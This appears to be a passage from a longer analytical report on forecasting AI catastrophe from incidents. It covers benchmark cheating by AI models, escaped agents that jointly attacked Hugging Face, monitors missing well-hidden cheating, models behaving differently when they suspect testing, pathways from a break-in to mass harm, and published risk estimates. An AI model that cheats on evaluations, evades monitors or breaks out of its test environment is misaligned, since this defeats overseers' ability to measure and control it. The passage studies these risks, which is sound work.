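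Even for plain cheating, the rate depends on the denominator. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and audited every run. When the models weren't told not to cheat, they cheated in 37.1 percent of successful runs, for example by searching the internet for published solutions. Only 41.5 percent of runs succeeded, so successful runs with cheating made up about 15 percent of all runs. Earlier audits of the same benchmark had found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs and in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The audits covered different models and used different methods, so their results don't show that cheating has become more common.

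### From a break-in to mass harm

Analysts of nuclear false alarms mostly agree on the steps that lead to war, though they disagree about how likely each one is. There is no agreed list of steps from an AI agent getting into someone else's server to mass deaths. On one possible path, the agent would have to keep its access after the owners noticed, gain control of something that can kill many people, and use it before anyone could stop it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models pathways from AI hazards to catastrophic harm, but describing a pathway doesn't show how likely it is.

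Others expect a catastrophe to happen in a different way. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system helps build much stronger versions of itself before people can understand them. This might not require a break-in, so the number of break-ins would be poor evidence about how likely it is. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, is more concerned about people using AI to oppress or kill others, and escaped test agents are poor evidence about how likely that is too. SecurityWeek's *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that debate over whether such scenarios are plausible intensified after several executives endorsed slowing AI development.

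The estimated risk of catastrophe depends heavily on closeness. Suppose, as an invented example, that two forecasters accept the three-step path that begins with a break-in. One gives each step a 10 percent chance, so closeness is one in 1,000. The other gives each step a 1 percent chance, so it is one in a million. The table shows the yearly risk of catastrophe for these two values and one in between, assuming that every incident happened as described.

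| Closeness (p) | 10 incidents a year | 20 incidents a year | 40 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% |

Finding twice as many incidents roughly doubles the estimated risk, but the estimate varies about a thousandfold depending on how close to catastrophe the incidents are assumed to have come. A forecaster could therefore learn of every hidden incident and still be almost as unsure about the risk as before.

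Unlike nuclear near misses, AI near misses can be rerun. Nobody can repeat Petrov's decision, but a company can restart an agent from the middle of a transcript, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and count how often it goes further. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* asks whether the agents would have manipulated Hugging Face's staff if that had been the easiest way to get the answers. OpenAI could test this with simulated staff. Such experiments can measure how often agents take the early steps toward a catastrophe, but nobody can safely test whether an agent would succeed in killing large numbers of people.

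### How quickly old incidents go out of date

Two nuclear false alarms a year apart tested much the same radars, computers and officers, but AI developers replace their models every few months, and even closely related models can behave differently. In reports dated six days apart in November 2026, Gray Swan gave cheating rates of 18.6 percent for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon, two Google models from the same family.

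A forecaster can therefore learn less about future incidents from past ones that ended safely. In the earlier example with a Beta distribution, ten such incidents lowered the mean closeness from 10 to 5 percent. If only two of the ten involved a model similar to the latest ones, and the forecaster ignores the rest, the mean falls only to 8.3 percent.

A lower rate of misbehaviour doesn't guarantee a lower risk either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the UK AI Security Institute's warning that the consequences could grow as models become more capable, even if they cheat no more often. If a new model cheats a tenth as often as the old one but does twenty times as much damage each time, the expected damage doubles. The risk can also fall quickly, since a company can fix a badly isolated test server much faster than a government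 can replace its early-warning satellites.

### What monitors miss

Most AI incidents stay hidden because monitoring failed to catch them or companies didn't disclose them. Observer selection has little effect, because incidents this small don't threaten the survival of the people who would study them.

The UK AISI uses a language model to read each tested model's reasoning and actions and flag any cheating. Its staff tested this monitor on examples of cheating that people had found by hand, and they treat the cheating rates it finds as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, had people confirm every case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms, but it warns that its tool may have missed other cases.

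If a monitor catches 80 percent of known examples, a forecaster can divide the measured rate by 0.8. This probably corrects too little, because the known examples are the ones people managed to find. A larger problem is that monitoring can get worse as models improve. Suppose a model cheats in 8 percent of runs and the monitor catches 90 percent of the cheating, for a measured rate of 7.2 percent. If the next model cheats just as often but hides it so well that the monitor catches only 10 percent, the measured rate falls to 0.8 percent. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

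Kouremetis found that the cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent under his strictest instruction not to cheat, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test, so an auditor who looked only for web searches would have overestimated the improvement.

Models also often suspect that someone is testing them. If they behave better when they do, tests understate how often they would misbehave in ordinary use. The Claude incidents suggest that tests can also overstate it, since Mythos 5 attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. A forecaster therefore can't correct test results simply by scaling them up.

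### A warning, or a failure caught early

People who became more worried in the summer of 2026 can point out how badly even specialists had misjudged what was happening. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators in METR's inquiry, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or perhaps the offshoots of a single agent, but not hundreds working together. She calls the attack a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last one.

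In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) look back on the year since Yudkowsky and Soares published their book of the same name, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They point out that the public learned only in August how much worse the incident had been than OpenAI's first announcements implied.

On this view, the lack of deaths is not very reassuring. The agents were trying to do well on a test and had no reason to kill anyone. A world heading for catastrophe would probably have harmless incidents first, because its early agents would also be too weak to do much damage. The incidents showed that agents will cross boundaries and cooperate without permission, and that their developer can take weeks to realise how serious this is. More capable agents would make both problems more dangerous.

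The more optimistic reading gives more weight to how the attack ended. Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026) accepts that the attack came sooner and was more dramatic than expected, which is a reason to worry more. But an "inferior Chinese cyber-defense" seemed to cope well and apparently nobody was harmed, which are reasons to worry less. The post concludes that the overall effect is indeterminate.

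Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, argues that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already implied that leading models could carry out an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Anyone who had followed that evidence should have learned little about the models' capabilities from the attack. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. If the main problem was poor isolation and badly designed tests, engineers can fix it, much as they improved American reactors after Three Mile Island. In that case, small failures are useful because they show what to fix before the stakes are higher.

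Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance that we live in a dangerous world, where an AI catastrophe is likely. Suppose also that an attack like the one on Hugging Face had a 90 percent chance of happening by now in a dangerous world and a 60 percent chance in a safer one. Learning of the attack raises the forecaster's estimate from 10 percent to 14 percent. The forecaster then learns that the defenders stopped the agents within days and that nobody got hurt. If this outcome had a 50 percent chance in a dangerous world and a 90 percent chance in a safer one, the estimate falls to 8.5 percent, below the original 10 percent. But if early incidents end this well 85 percent of the time even in a dangerous world, the estimate falls only to 13.6 percent.

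So the two sides disagree mainly about what a dangerous world would look like at this stage. The worried side is probably right that it would look much like ours, so the absence of casualties is weak evidence of safety. OpenAI was slow to act on the signs its staff had seen in late May, which is better evidence about the risk. This seems to justify a modest increase in the estimated risk, but not a large one, because the attack provided no evidence about the later steps towards mass harm.

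### What each reading predicts

Future incidents should help to show which reading is closer to the truth.

| What to watch | If the incidents are early warnings | If people are catching failures early |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from each year's worst incident | Grows as models improve | Stays small |
| Time until someone notices | Weeks or months, often thanks to an outsider | Hours or days, usually thanks to the developer |
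| Failures that companies already know about | Happen again in new models or at other companies | Stop after a fix |
| Serious incidents per run, with equally good monitoring | Stay level or rise | Fall |

Repeated failures would be especially worrying. Catching a failure early reduces future risk only if the people who could repeat it find out and change something. At Davis-Besse, the operators caught a stuck valve in time, but the manufacturer did not pass the lesson on, and the same fault led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island eighteen months later.

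Reported incidents might drop because agents are behaving better or because they are hiding their misbehaviour better. To help tell which, a company could secretly add transcripts of known misbehaviour to its records and count how many its monitors find. If the monitors still find nearly all of them, the drop is evidence that agents are behaving better, and anyone who would worry more after another break-in should worry less after a year with few incidents.

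### Published estimates of an AI catastrophe

The best-known estimates come from asking people or AI models for their judgement, not from adding up incidents. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In September the institute launched a dashboard of four leading AI models' forecasts of similar events. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) compares these forecasts with the experts' answers. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports 272 experts' views on 24 kinds of risk.

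Some people at AI companies have given much higher estimates. Franzen reports one by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Wilkins reports one by Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) reports the highest, from the safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic.

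| Who | When in 2026 | What counts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | May–June | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of people within five years | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| The same, if AI progress is slow | May–June | The same | 0.08%, 1%, 2% |
| The same, if AI progress is rapid | May–June | The same | 1%, 5%, 10% |
| Median of four AI models | September | AI causes the deaths of at least 10% of people | 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
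| 272 experts, MIT AI Risk Initiative | June | A much lower bar, explained below | At least 10% within five years, for each of 18 risks |
| Hubinger | September | Human extinction | Over 10% within ten years |
| Christiano | November | AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | About 20% within a year |
| Jurkovic | November | "Risk to humanity" | 50% by 2030 |

The MIT figures look alarming partly because of how catastrophe was defined. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that it meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Definitions based on money can produce odd results. A commenter on *Probability of AI-caused disaster* asked whether the roughly $1 trillion effect on the technology sector when the Chinese AI model DeepSeek went viral would count as a disaster.

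Asking about each risk separately probably raised the figures too, as it did in Tetlock and Lebow's study of the Cuban missile crisis. If 18 risks each had an independent 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent. Yet the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2031 at one in four at most. The MIT risks overlap, and some concern harms the institute did not ask about, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper on the MIT study, reports that even with practical safeguards, the study's experts put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

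The institute's experts gave a 62 percent chance of a serious AI accident by 2050, about 30 times their figure for a global catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Some of the forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe reached that size. The optimistic reading of the 2026 incidents is that they will have this effect.

The estimates also depend on how fast forecasters expect AI to improve. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and the medians behaved like averages, an overall 2 percent risk of catastrophe by 2050 would imply that the experts gave rapid progress about a 25 percent chance. Raising that chance to 75 percent would raise the risk to 4 percent. That adjustment seems reasonable, because Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasters had expected too little progress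 over the previous 18 months, and that superforecasters had been furthest off.

Forecasters' past accuracy doesn't clearly show whose estimates to believe. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts who made predictions in 2022 were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025. AI models now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that nobody yet knows how much of this skill carries over to less traditional questions. The four models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent.

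Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that numbers like Hubinger's sound scientific but are not based on data, and Axios reports that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. The near-miss sum helps show why this is largely right. Suppose there are 20 serious incidents a year and any catastrophe would start with one of them. Christiano's estimate of 20 percent within a year then implies a closeness of about one in 100, while the AI models' estimate of 0.01 percent for the next 12 months implies one in 200,000. Their definitions of catastrophe differ, but much of the 2,000-fold gap must come from different beliefs about what would follow an incident.

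### Whether July 2026 changed the numbers

The experts answered the institute's survey a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and the AI models made their forecasts two months after it. The median for 2050 was 2 percent in the survey and 6 percent on the dashboard. Because the forecasters were different, the difference isn't evidence that the attack tripled anyone's estimate.

The institute's summary of the experts' written reasons mentions the speed of AI progress and the time society needs to adapt, but not a count of past incidents. The AI models may rely on incidents more directly. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models search the web, forecast every week and list their key sources. The dashboard should therefore show how their forecasts change after the next major incident, though it started too late to do so for this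 one.

Several people have described changing their minds. The economist Joshua Gans was an optimist who wanted to wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. He writes in *It’s worse* (2026) that after reading METR's analysis he thinks the time to act has come, much sooner than he had imagined. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who for years had found the arguments for AI risk intellectually convincing without quite believing them. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* collects more reactions, including one from an OpenAI researcher who seemed spooked.

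These accounts show that the attack impressed people, but forecasters should allow for the fact that people whose opinions changed have a reason to publish an essay about it, while those who still estimate the same 2 percent chance of catastrophe usually don't. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* argues that little about the attack was new, and asks why this one had such an effect. If it did because it made a better story, some of the change in opinion came from how vivid the story was rather than from evidence.

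The best way to find out whether estimates moved would be for the institute to ask the same experts the same questions again.
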